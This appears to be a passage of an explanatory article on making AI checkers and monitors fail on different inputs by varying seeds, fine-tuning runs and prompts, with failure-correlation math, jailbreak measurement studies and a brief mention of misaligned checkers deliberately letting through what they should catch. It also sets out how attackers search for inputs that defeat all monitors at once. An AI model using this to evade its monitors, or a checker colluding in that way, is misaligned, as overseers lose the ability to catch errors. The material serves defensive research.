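# Random seeds, fine-tuning runs and prompts as cheap sources of diversity among AI models

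## What can differ when the architecture and data stay the same

Diversity among AI models is the extent to which they fail on different inputs. It matters when people use several models to check one another's answers or guard the same system, because a second model adds protection only on inputs where the first fails and the second does not. If both models come from the same training procedure, one flaw may make both fail. Comparing their answers won't reveal a mistake they share, because the answers will agree.

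Language models now routinely grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply the reward signal for training other models and monitor deployed systems. These uses assume that the checker and the checked model fail differently, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) that hardly anyone tests this assumption. In their example, one checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the worse checker also makes every error the better one makes, the rate rises tenfold to 5%, although neither model's accuracy has changed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) examines the same problem in software, where one model writes a program, another defends it and a third looks for vulnerabilities. If all three come from one model, the second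 and third are likely to miss the kinds of vulnerability that the first leaves.

A developer who wants models that differ could use another company's model, or build a second system with a different architecture and different data. It is cheaper to keep everything the developer fixes before training starts (architecture, data, objective and settings) and change only the random choices, the last stage of training or the instructions. How much the resulting models differ depends on how they are made.

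### Where chance enters

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them gradually to bring the network's outputs on example data closer to the desired ones. A language model's first and longest training stage is pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge, varied body of text. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The term here includes the post-training that makes a chatbot helpful and safe. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as any such intermediate phase, typically with more code, mathematics and instructions in the data, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

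A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, which is one training of a model from start to finish. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of these choices: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. They trained pools of 100 small classifiers, varying only one of the three at a time. Different starting weights often produced the most disagreement among models of similar accuracy. Changing the data order or dropout tended to leave predictions more consistent.

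That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get variety from fine-tuning, because every fine-tuning run starts from the base model's weights. The seed can then affect only data order, dropout and any new parts the developer adds. But Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single bit of the starting weights produces as much disagreement as separate runs normally show. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) reproduced the result, though the effect depended on how long training lasted.

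### Four ways to get a second model

From cheapest to dearest, someone who already has one model can try the following.

1. A new prompt. The prompt is the text of instructions that a model receives along with its input. One copy might get instructions to look for security holes and another to look for breaches of company policy. This costs a few minutes of writing, and the two copies have identical weights.
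2. A new fine-tuning run. Two models fine-tuned separately from the same base model form a shared-base pair. The extra cost can be tiny: for one language model, *EngGPT2* (2026) puts all of post-training at about 4,000 of some 250,000 hours of processor time, under 2%. It is not always so small. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe an open reasoning model whose post-training took about 9 of 56 days, since they repeated stages to find good settings and then added several days of reinforcement learning.
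3. A late branch of pretraining. The developer copies a partly trained model and continues each copy separately, for instance through midtraining, which took about 5% of the processor time for EngGPT2.
4. A full new pretraining run, with new starting weights and a new data order from the first step. Two models of one recipe made this way form a separate-run pair, and the developer pays nearly the whole bill twice.

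At least two projects have already branched a model late in training. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice in parallel and then merged the results into one model. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) describes a small language model with two branches that differed only in the seed for shuffling data. After the researchers merged the checkpoints within each branch, the overall scores were nearly equal, at 49.49 and 49.55, but one branch was stronger on general knowledge and reasoning and the other on mathematics and code. Both projects merged their branches because they wanted one better model, but a developer who wants two checkers could keep the branches separate.

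Two models have more in common when the difference between them takes less compute to create. They probably share more failures too, but this needs to be measured.

### Underspecification

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data before training and measure the model's accuracy on it afterwards. This is an in-distribution test, because the held-out data comes from the same source as the training data. Inputs are out of distribution when they differ in kind from the training data. Examples are photographs from a camera that a clinic bought after collecting its training data, and recordings of volunteers when the model was trained on audiobooks. A model can do very well on the held-out data but badly on out-of-distribution inputs.

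The standard account of underspecification is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues later published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (2022). They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. This becomes a problem when the models differ in some way that matters. Suppose seed *s* produces a model *f*ₛ with held-out error E(*f*ₛ) and error T(*f*ₛ) on some other test that the developer cares about, such as photographs from the new camera. The pipeline does not determine T if E(*f*ₛ) is practically the same for every seed but T(*f*ₛ) is not. Choosing the model with the best held-out score then gives little control over T.

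A model can also score well on held-out data and fail in use because of a flaw that a new seed won't fix. Suppose every example of some attack is labelled harmless in a security filter's training data. Any model that fits the data well learns to let that attack through, and it still scores well on held-out data that carry the same wrong label. The developer has to change the data, the objective or the architecture, or add another kind of check.

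The failure share, θ(*x*), is the fraction of a recipe's possible runs that fail on input *x*. A defect that the recipe produces in every model has θ(*x*) = 1 on the inputs it affects. When θ(*x*) is strictly between 0 and 1, the outcome depends on the run, and a second run may succeed where the first failed. For example, Jordan trained 60,000 networks with one recipe on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and 36.2% of them classified one test image correctly. The failure share of that image is therefore about 0.64.

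Few people can do 60,000 runs, and a handful of runs cannot prove that a defect is universal. If θ(*x*) is 0.8, all five runs in a set of five will still fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But a single success shows that the recipe does not always produce the failure.

### What changing the seed does

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training a set of models with the same recipe, changing only details that had no practical effect on the held-out score, chiefly the seed. They then ran stress tests, which check requirements that the held-out data do not cover, and compared the spread of scores on these tests with the spread on the held-out data. If the scores vary much more on a stress test, the recipe leaves the tested behaviour undetermined.

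*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarises a vision experiment in which the team trained fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. The fifty performed almost equally on the usual ImageNet validation photographs. On ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to the test photographs, the scores on some corruptions varied by orders of magnitude more. The results didn't point to one good seed, since a model's ranking on one corruption could be a poor guide to its ranking on another. The team saw a similar pattern with a larger model pretrained on 300 million images when they varied the seed only during fine-tuning. This second result matters more for cheap diversity, because those models shared a base and still performed differently on unfamiliar inputs.

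The seed also mattered in medical models. D'Amour and colleagues tested models trained with one recipe to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On a type of camera absent from the training data, performance varied across seeds more than one would expect from standard validation. In models that recognise skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy for particular skin types varied. The team also examined models built on BERT, an early pretrained language model, and found that the same recipe could produce models that relied more or less heavily on correlations between gender and occupation, depending on the seed.

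Jordan later showed that part of the measured spread in accuracy between seeds is noise from small test sets. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images in half and found that, after full training, the seeds that did best on one half did almost no better than average on the other. With this noise removed, the standard deviation of accuracy across 1,000 image classifiers was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set far from the training photographs. The spread out of distribution was therefore real and more than seven times as large, but still small in absolute terms in that experiment.

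There is good evidence that fine-tuning runs can differ substantially even when they start from identical weights. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition language model from the same weights with six seeds on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The six word error rates lay within 0.04 points of one another on held-out audiobook speech but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate speech collection, where the seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst. Most of the spread in the study's fairness measures remained after the researchers switched off dropout, which suggests that data order was the main cause, though they did not control every source of randomness in the hardware. The effect weakened when they enlarged the training set to 960 hours and made it more varied. A developer who improves the data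 may therefore lose some of the diversity from seeds, but this matters little if the models fail less.

Variation between runs is not always useful. Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task and estimated a true standard deviation of 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller version. The larger version varied more because its training was unstable, with test accuracy differing by more than 15 points between runs. A set of models that differ mainly because a few runs failed has weak members and provides little extra protection.

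D'Amour and colleagues concluded that held-out accuracy is not enough to validate a model, because properties that matter in use may depend on a choice as arbitrary as the seed. They wanted developers to write down their further requirements and test for them. The advice has spread slowly. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) still had to urge researchers in medical imaging to allow for variation between seeds when comparing models.

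They saw the variation as a defect, but someone assembling a group of checkers can use it. However, a spread in scores does not show whether two models fail on the same inputs. If one model gets 70% of blurred photographs right and another gets 60%, the worse model may fail on every photograph that the better one does, in which case adding it catches no further errors. Equal scores can also hide differences between models. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 small networks on financial data, changing only the starting weights. They found that models of similar accuracy could give markedly different explanations of which facts about the same applicant counted most. Those models may or may not reach different decisions about an unusual applicant.

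How much a given difference between models helps depends on where the failures come from. Chance errors happen when ordinary inputs fall where a model is weak. An outside attacker searches for inputs that defeat the models, and may know how the defence works. A policy trained against the models, meaning another model rewarded for whatever the checkers score highly, can come to exploit their errors without any human attacker. Misaligned checkers pursue aims their developers did not intend, and may deliberately let through what they were supposed to catch.

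## Measuring whether two models fail on the same inputs

A set of checkers lets a mistake or an attack through when all of its models fail on the same input, or, if they vote, when the models that fail outvote the others. How often that happens depends on the accuracy of each model and on how the failure share θ(*x*) varies across inputs.

### From the failure share to joint failures

Suppose a developer trains *n* models of one recipe in separate runs. On a given input *x*, each model has a probability θ(*x*) of failing. The random choices in one run do not affect another run, so the probability that all *n* fail on *x* is θ(*x*)ⁿ. The average over the inputs that the models will meet in use, written E, is

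P(all *n* fail) = E[θⁿ].

Let *p* = E[θ] be the failure rate of an average model. For two models, the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − *p*², gives

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ).

Two models that failed independently would both fail with probability *p*². For two runs of one recipe, the probability is *p*² plus the variance of θ. Variance is never negative, so on average the two runs fail together at least as often as independent models would, and more often unless θ is practically the same for every input. The runs are independent, but their failures can be correlated because both models receive the same input. If the first model fails, the input is probably hard, so the second is more likely to fail too.

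Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides the output. Their θ(*x*) was the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on *x*. They compared the situation to tossing two coins under a randomly chosen condition that gives both coins either a 40% or a 60% chance of tails. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. The formula describes an average over all the pairs that the recipe could produce. Two particular models may happen to have failures that don't overlap at all, so it is worth testing the specific models that will be deployed.

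A shared-base pair needs an extra term, because its two models inherit the same base model *b* and are not two fresh draws from the recipe. Let θ_*b*(*x*) be the fraction of fine-tuning runs from *b* that fail on *x*. Then

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ) + E[Var_*b*(θ_*b*)],

where the last term is the variance of the failure share between base models, averaged over inputs. It cannot be negative either. If the recipe is the same, shared-base pairs therefore fail together at least as often, on average, as separate-run pairs. The algebra leaves open whether the difference is large enough to justify a second pretraining run.

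Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs, and most were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some of the common faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers.

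Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests came from five coding tools and were in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still reduced the mean number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the single programs' failures came from one bad program, which two sound partners can outvote. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, with a maximum of 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed because of the same shared fault. Many of the programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, as the task required.

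This was one small task, but a wider study suggests the same. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve language models and 224 programming problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, combining models in that study improved reliability by less than half as much as independent failures would predict, and the choice of models mattered far more than the prompts or the programming language.

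### Five models that each fail on a tenth of inputs

The table compares three ways θ could produce a 10% failure rate in each of five models from separate runs of one recipe.

| Case | θ(*x*) | Two given models both fail | All five fail | Three or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.1 on every input | 1% | 0.001% | 0.86% |
| Blind spot | 1 on 5% of inputs, about 0.053 on the rest | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
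| Coin toss | about 0.53 on 19% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 5.3% | 0.77% | 10.4% |

If any one model can raise the alarm, the system fails only when all five models fail. That happens on one in 100,000 inputs (0.1⁵) in the even case and on 5% of inputs in the blind-spot case. In the blind-spot case, five models therefore have half the failure rate of one, and a hundred models would do no better than five.

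Under a majority vote, the system fails when three or more models do. In the even case, this makes failure over 800 times as common as under the any-alarm rule, though still much rarer than with a single model. In the coin-toss case, the vote is slightly worse than a single model, at 10.4% against 10%. A vote can do worse because, as Eckhardt and Lee explained, the majority is usually wrong on inputs where θ(*x*) is above one half, and adding voters makes that more likely. They also proved that if θ never exceeds one half, a vote does at least as well on average as a single version.

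The any-alarm rule raises more false alarms than a majority vote. If each of five models wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, independently of the others, the any-alarm rule flags 4.9% of harmless inputs, while a majority vote flags about one in 100,000. The gap would be smaller if the models tended to wrongly flag the same inputs. A 4.9% rate may be acceptable if flagged inputs only go to a second check, but probably not if the system blocks customers.

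In both the blind-spot and the coin-toss case, two given models fail together on 5.3% of inputs, and the correlation between their failures is Var(θ)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) ≈ 0.47. But all five models fail together more than six times as often in the blind-spot case. Judging a set of five therefore requires counting the inputs on which all five fail, because pairwise figures don't show this difference.

A popular summary has the same weakness. It is the effective number of independent models,

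*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r̄*),

where *r̄* is the average correlation between two models' errors. It comes to about 1.7 in both cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who studied language models used as judges, warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. It does give a quick sense of how much a panel's agreement is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and counted them right when they matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one, much as in the blind-spot case. Some of those labels may be debatable, since the sample deliberately included items on which people disagreed. The panel's vote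 scored 72.0% and its best member alone 71.8%.

### When an attacker chooses the input

All these percentages assume that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can choose them. An attacker who knows the recipe but cannot reach the deployed models can train a few models with it and look for the input with the largest θ(*x*), since five unseen models will all fail there with probability θ(*x*)⁵. In the even case, no input is better than any other, and each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success. In the coin-toss case, the best inputs have a 4% chance. In the blind-spot case, the best inputs always work against any set of models trained with that recipe.

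An attacker who can try inputs on the deployed models needs only one input on which they all fail, whether or not other runs would fail on it. Even if θ is 0.1 for every input, ten million candidates contain about 100 that defeat all five models, and a random search would need about 100,000 tries on average to find the first. Against a majority vote of the same models, the average is about 117 tries. Real attackers also have better methods than random search, and some attacks found on one model transfer to another. A very low rate of joint failure on random inputs protects well against chance errors, but it doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker with enough attempts.

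Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same model to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks. For two detectors A and B of different designs, the chance that both miss an attack is

*Q*_A *Q*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where *Q*_A and *Q*_B are their average miss rates. The covariance replaces the variance in the formula for two runs of one recipe, and unlike a variance it can be negative. Two different designs can therefore do better than independence, if each is strong where the other is weak. A new seed cannot achieve this on average, because every run of a recipe has the same expected weaknesses. Different prompts or different fine-tuning data might.

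They also recommended measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, because attackers control the mix. If detector A misses 30% of password attacks and 2% of network floods, and B does the reverse, each misses 16% of an even mix. If their misses were independent, both would miss 2.6% of that mix. But they can't both miss more than 2% of either type, because one of them misses only 2% of it. That limit holds for any mix of the two types, though an attacker may still find a particular password attack that both detectors miss every time.

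### A measuring procedure

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is a careful example of how to measure whether two language models fail on the same inputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. The paper's method can also be used for other kinds of failure.

1. Choose inputs that are out of distribution and resemble what the models must withstand. The team took 3,212 jailbreak prompts from seven public collections, after removing prompts that overlapped with the safety-training data.
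2. Run every model on the same inputs, several times each and with the same settings. The team collected 20 responses per prompt from each model.
3. Label every response as a failure or a success and compute each model's failure rate on each input. This gives a profile, one rate per input.
4. Correlate the profiles of two models across inputs, and correct the result for sampling noise.
5. Repeat this for shared-base pairs and separate-run pairs of the same recipe, and compare the averages.

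In the fifth step, the team found an average correlation of 0.984 for shared-base pairs and 0.811 for separate-run pairs. They calculated intervals for such figures by resampling the prompts. These intervals show how much a figure might change with other prompts, but not with other base models, so the comparison needs several pretraining runs. Someone with only one base model can measure only shared-base pairs, and so can't tell how much diversity a new pretraining run would have added.

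The first step matters as much for language tasks as for the image and speech models described earlier. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same weights to judge whether one sentence implies another. On held-out data, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label on 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 examples, about a third of the number a typical model got wrong, although a few of those examples seem to be mislabeled. The researchers then tested the models on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

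But unfamiliar inputs do not always reveal a difference. On five of the six main categories in the second test, the models performed fairly consistently. Testing several kinds of unfamiliar input and reporting each separately is safer than relying on one.

Inputs on which every model succeeds, or every model fails, don't distinguish one pair of models from another. They should still be included when measuring how often models fail together, because failures shared by every model do the most damage. If joint failures are rare, the test also needs many inputs. After 3,000 inputs without a joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

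Correlation compares how two models' failure rates vary across inputs and ignores how high those rates are, so two models correlate perfectly even if one fails exactly twice as often as the other on every input. Average scores show how often each model fails overall, but not how its failures vary across inputs. A report on a pair of checkers needs the correlation, each model's failure rate and the rate at which both fail together.

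### Correcting for sampling noise

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. If a model's true failure rate on a prompt is 0.5, the rate measured from 20 responses has a standard error of 0.11. Two identical models will therefore have somewhat different measured failure rates on the same prompts, and this noise is easy to mistake for diversity.

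On average, independent noise leaves the covariance between two profiles unchanged but increases the variance of each profile. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it comes out too low. Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904:

*r*_corrected = *r* / √(ρ_A ρ_B).

Here ρ_A and ρ_B are the reliabilities of the two profiles, meaning how well each would correlate with a fresh measurement of the same model. To estimate a reliability, Chang and colleagues split a model's 20 responses to each prompt into the odd-numbered and the even-numbered ones, computed a profile from each half and correlated the two. A half has only ten responses per prompt and is noisier than the whole. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this:

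ρ = 2*r*_half / (1 + *r*_half).

For example, suppose the profiles of models A and B correlate at 0.77, which suggests a fair amount of diversity. The two halves of A's responses correlate at 0.80, and those of B's at 0.70. The reliabilities are then 1.6/1.8 ≈ 0.89 and 1.4/1.7 ≈ 0.82, and the square root of their product is about 0.86. The corrected correlation is 0.77/0.86 ≈ 0.90, so noise accounted for more than half of the gap between 0.77 and 1. With few responses or few prompts, the corrected value is unstable and can even be slightly above 1.

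The rate of joint failure needs no such correction. Multiplying the two models' measured failure rates on each input and averaging the products over inputs estimates how often both models fail when each gets one attempt, provided the models are sampled independently. An attacker who can resend the same prompt is more likely to succeed. A prompt that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

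### Error consistency

Researchers who compare image classifiers often use a different measure. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call it error consistency. It starts from the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, *c*_obs. Accurate models agree often by chance, so the measure discounts the agreement that independent models with the same accuracies, *a*₁ and *a*₂, would show:

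*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

What remains is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare human raters:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

A κ of 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs, 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a negative value means they agree less than that. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of inputs by chance. In the blind-spot case they agree on 90.5%, which gives κ = (0.905 − 0.82)/0.18 ≈ 0.47.

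Cohen's κ equals the correlation between two models' failures when the models have equal error rates, and differs from it when they don't. For example, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5%. If the worse one makes every error that the better one makes, κ is 0.64 and the correlation is 0.69. Both figures make the checkers look usefully different, although the worse one catches nothing that the better one misses. Geirhos and colleagues reject correlation because it does not measure agreement, whereas Kohli rejects κ because it mixes up how common errors are with how much they depend on each other. For someone choosing a second checker, the share of the first model's failures that the second one catches is simpler and more useful than either measure.

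The difference between κ and a correlation of failure rates matters more for language models. Error consistency (κ) uses one right-or-wrong result per input and corrects only for chance agreement. If a model fails 80% of the time on half of the inputs and 20% of the time on the other half, two exact copies, each sampled once per input, will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of inputs. Chance predicts 50%, so κ is only 0.36, even though the correlation between the copies' true failure rates is 1. One copy is sometimes right where the other is wrong, but a second response from the same copy would be right just as often. The corrected correlation therefore suits models whose answers to the same input vary, while κ is suitable when the answer is always the same.

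Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen image classifiers of various architectures, all trained on ImageNet, and found strong error consistency on distorted images such as silhouettes and line drawings. The classifiers were more consistent with one another than people were, so even a new architecture does not guarantee different failures. The confidence intervals in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) show that a gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to rank the models. Two of the original tests used only 160 images per observer, and a developer who wants to choose between two candidate pairs of checkers by their κ will need far more inputs.

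### Errors in the judge

There are usually too many responses to read by hand, often tens of thousands, so a language model judges which ones are failures. If the judge makes the same mistake on both models' responses to a prompt, it records a shared failure that didn't happen or misses one that did. This is especially likely when the two models share a base, because their responses are often nearly identical and the judge will tend to repeat its mistake.

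Chang and colleagues used WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, which missed many of them on jailbreak prompts. The models failed on 53% of responses by WildGuard's labels, but the team put the figure at about 28% after an audit. To find out whether such errors had created the difference between shared-base and separate-run pairs, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one or how WildGuard had labelled it. The correlation was 0.203 higher for shared-base pairs by WildGuard's labels and 0.156 higher by the human labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294). The difference was real, although WildGuard's errors may have exaggerated it.

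A second AI judge is a weak substitute for human labels. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in one benchmark, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second one raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. The correlation between the errors of the large commercial models and those of smaller open models was much lower, at about 0.07, so a weaker judge from outside the leading group can be a useful cross-check even though it makes more mistakes.

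An analysis that treats every vote as a separate observation will understate the uncertainty, because adding judges or responses does not add inputs. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, the difference between two systems was significant when the test pooled all the votes but not when it counted each item once. Similarly, 20 responses to one prompt give a more precise failure rate for that prompt but no evidence about how the models behave on other prompts.

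## Changing only the prompt or the fine-tuning run

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model again, with the same weights and prompt but a different sampling seed. This seed fixes the random choices the model makes while writing an answer, unlike the training seeds discussed so far. A new prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, while a new fine-tuning run changes them.

### Asking the same model again

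The temperature setting controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens, which affects how much its answers vary. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Changing only the seed altered the label of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, averaged over the four models.

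In theory, temperature 0 should produce no flips. Some of the flips that do occur come from tiny rounding differences in the hardware, and others from the judge, which sometimes labeled identical answers differently. The judge accounts for at least 9 of one model's 81 flips at that temperature. Using three labels also inflates the count. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of requests with a flip across all 20 answers falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

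Most requests got the same label every time. The unstable ones were largely borderline, especially requests for copyrighted text. For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the requests about self-harm were this unstable, and safety training probably gives clearer guidance on those.

Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that a model with a given prompt fails on input *x* in one attempt. A new sampling seed doesn't change *q*(*x*), so two attempts both fail with probability *q*(*x*)². If a checker misses an attack half the time, running it twice and acting on any alarm cuts the miss rate to 25%. Running it again doesn't help if it misses the attack every time. Resampling can reduce how often the checker misses an attack, but it doesn't change which inputs the model can fail on.

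A majority vote over many samples settles on the model's most common answer. For one of Larsen's models, a single answer matched the majority of all 20 answers on 92.5% of requests, and the majority of three answers matched it on 95.1%. Voting makes the decision more consistent, even when the model's usual answer is wrong.

An attacker can resample too. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, the model complied at least once, and for half of these the expected number of attempts before the first success was two or fewer. The other combinations are not necessarily safe, because a model that complies 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of refusing 20 times in a row. The requests also contained no jailbreaks, so these figures are weak evidence of how stable a model is under a determined attack.

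### New wording and new personas

A new prompt can change *q*(*x*) itself. Repeating the same prompt also produces some variation, so a developer has to compare the effect of rewording with the effect of repetition to find out whether *q*(*x*) changed.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) separates the effect of changing a prompt's persona from the effect of rewording it. Language models rewrote complaints in the voices of 36 personas, or kinds of people, and a model called Jev chose a remedy for each version. The distance between two of Jev's decisions was the largest difference in the probability it gave to any outcome or group of outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.021 when Jev judged the same text twice, 0.058 when the options came in reverse order, 0.091 for two paraphrases in the same persona, and 0.092 for two paraphrases in different personas. Rewording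 a complaint therefore changed Jev's decisions about four times as much as repeating the same text, and changing the persona as well added almost nothing. Persona effects that held up across both sets of rewrites explained only about 1.6% of the variation in how likely Jev was to award money for the same complaint.

Jev's preferred remedy stayed the same across all 36 versions of a complaint for 63% of complaints in one set of rewrites and 74% in the other. The experiment gave personas to the people complaining, so it is only indirect evidence about giving a persona to the checker.

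Rewording the prompt also seems to shift models' scores on tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not in a consistent direction across models or tests. So a developer can't assume that a phrasing that made one model more careful will do the same for another.

Giving a strong checker a persona may change very little. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges under six personas meant to distort their verdicts. The accuracy of the best judge, Qwen3-14B, stayed between 89.32% and 89.40%. The judge could have made the same number of errors on different inputs, but more likely it gave nearly the same verdicts throughout. A weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost about 10 percentage points under a lenient persona. This change doesn't help, because a lenient judge probably still accepts most of what it accepted before, along with other things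 it used to reject.

Research on simulating people has also found that giving a model many personas produces little variety in its choices. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared real people's choices about subtitles with those of leading models playing the same people. The models' choices varied 8 to 20 times less across personas than the people's did, and one model's choices didn't vary at all. The facts in the persona descriptions did not predict the people's choices, so the models may not have ignored anything useful.

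Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas, each combining up to 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. On a personality questionnaire, most models' answers formed a few clusters, while those of 2,058 real people were spread much more evenly. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely raised coverage, the share of real people whose answers were close to those of at least one persona.

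Fine-tuning one Llama model to play characters lowered its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, and the fine-tuned model gave the middle answer to 84% of the questions. Yet the same model used a wider range of answers than any other model when it rated moral dilemmas. A result from one task may not hold for another, so a developer would have to measure diversity on the task the checkers will do.

None of these studies measured whether two prompts make a checker miss different things, though Hossain and colleagues came closer. In their main panel, five open models each judged pairs of responses with two prompts. With one prompt, the model chose the better response. With the other, it rated each response before comparing them. A model's errors under the two prompts were slightly less correlated than the errors of two different models on one benchmark, by 0.078, but more correlated on another, by 0.19.

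On 400 of the pairs, adding the rating prompt raised the effective number of judges from 2.8 to 3.75 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 70.5% to 60.3%. Part of the drop came from counting ties as wrong, but even with every tie settled by a coin toss, the ten judges would have scored only about 67%. The rest probably occurred because the rating prompt made the individual models less accurate. A worse prompt can easily lower the correlation between errors, because it adds errors of its own.

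*SynthAVE* (2026) reports the more usual pattern, in which a new prompt adds little compared with a model from a new family. It tested 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, that checked labels for online shops. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and all 21 together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

Changing the prompt is probably most useful when a model fails because it was not looking for the right thing. A copy told to check only for leaked passwords may notice one that a general reviewer misses. But no prompt will make the model catch a vulnerability it does not understand. A developer can easily tell the two cases apart by running the new prompt repeatedly on inputs that the first checker nearly always misses. If the new prompt keeps missing them too, the developer needs a model with different weights.

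### One hundred fine-tuning runs of BERT

In the best-known demonstration that fine-tuning runs can differ, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. The 100 models scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, but their scores on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%.

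The swapped sentences came from a larger test of sentence pairs that expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This usually works on the ordinary data, so a model can score well there with or without it. In the category where the models varied most, the shortcut always gives the wrong answer, and guessing would score 50%. The table shows the 100 models' accuracy on the five kinds of sentence in that category.

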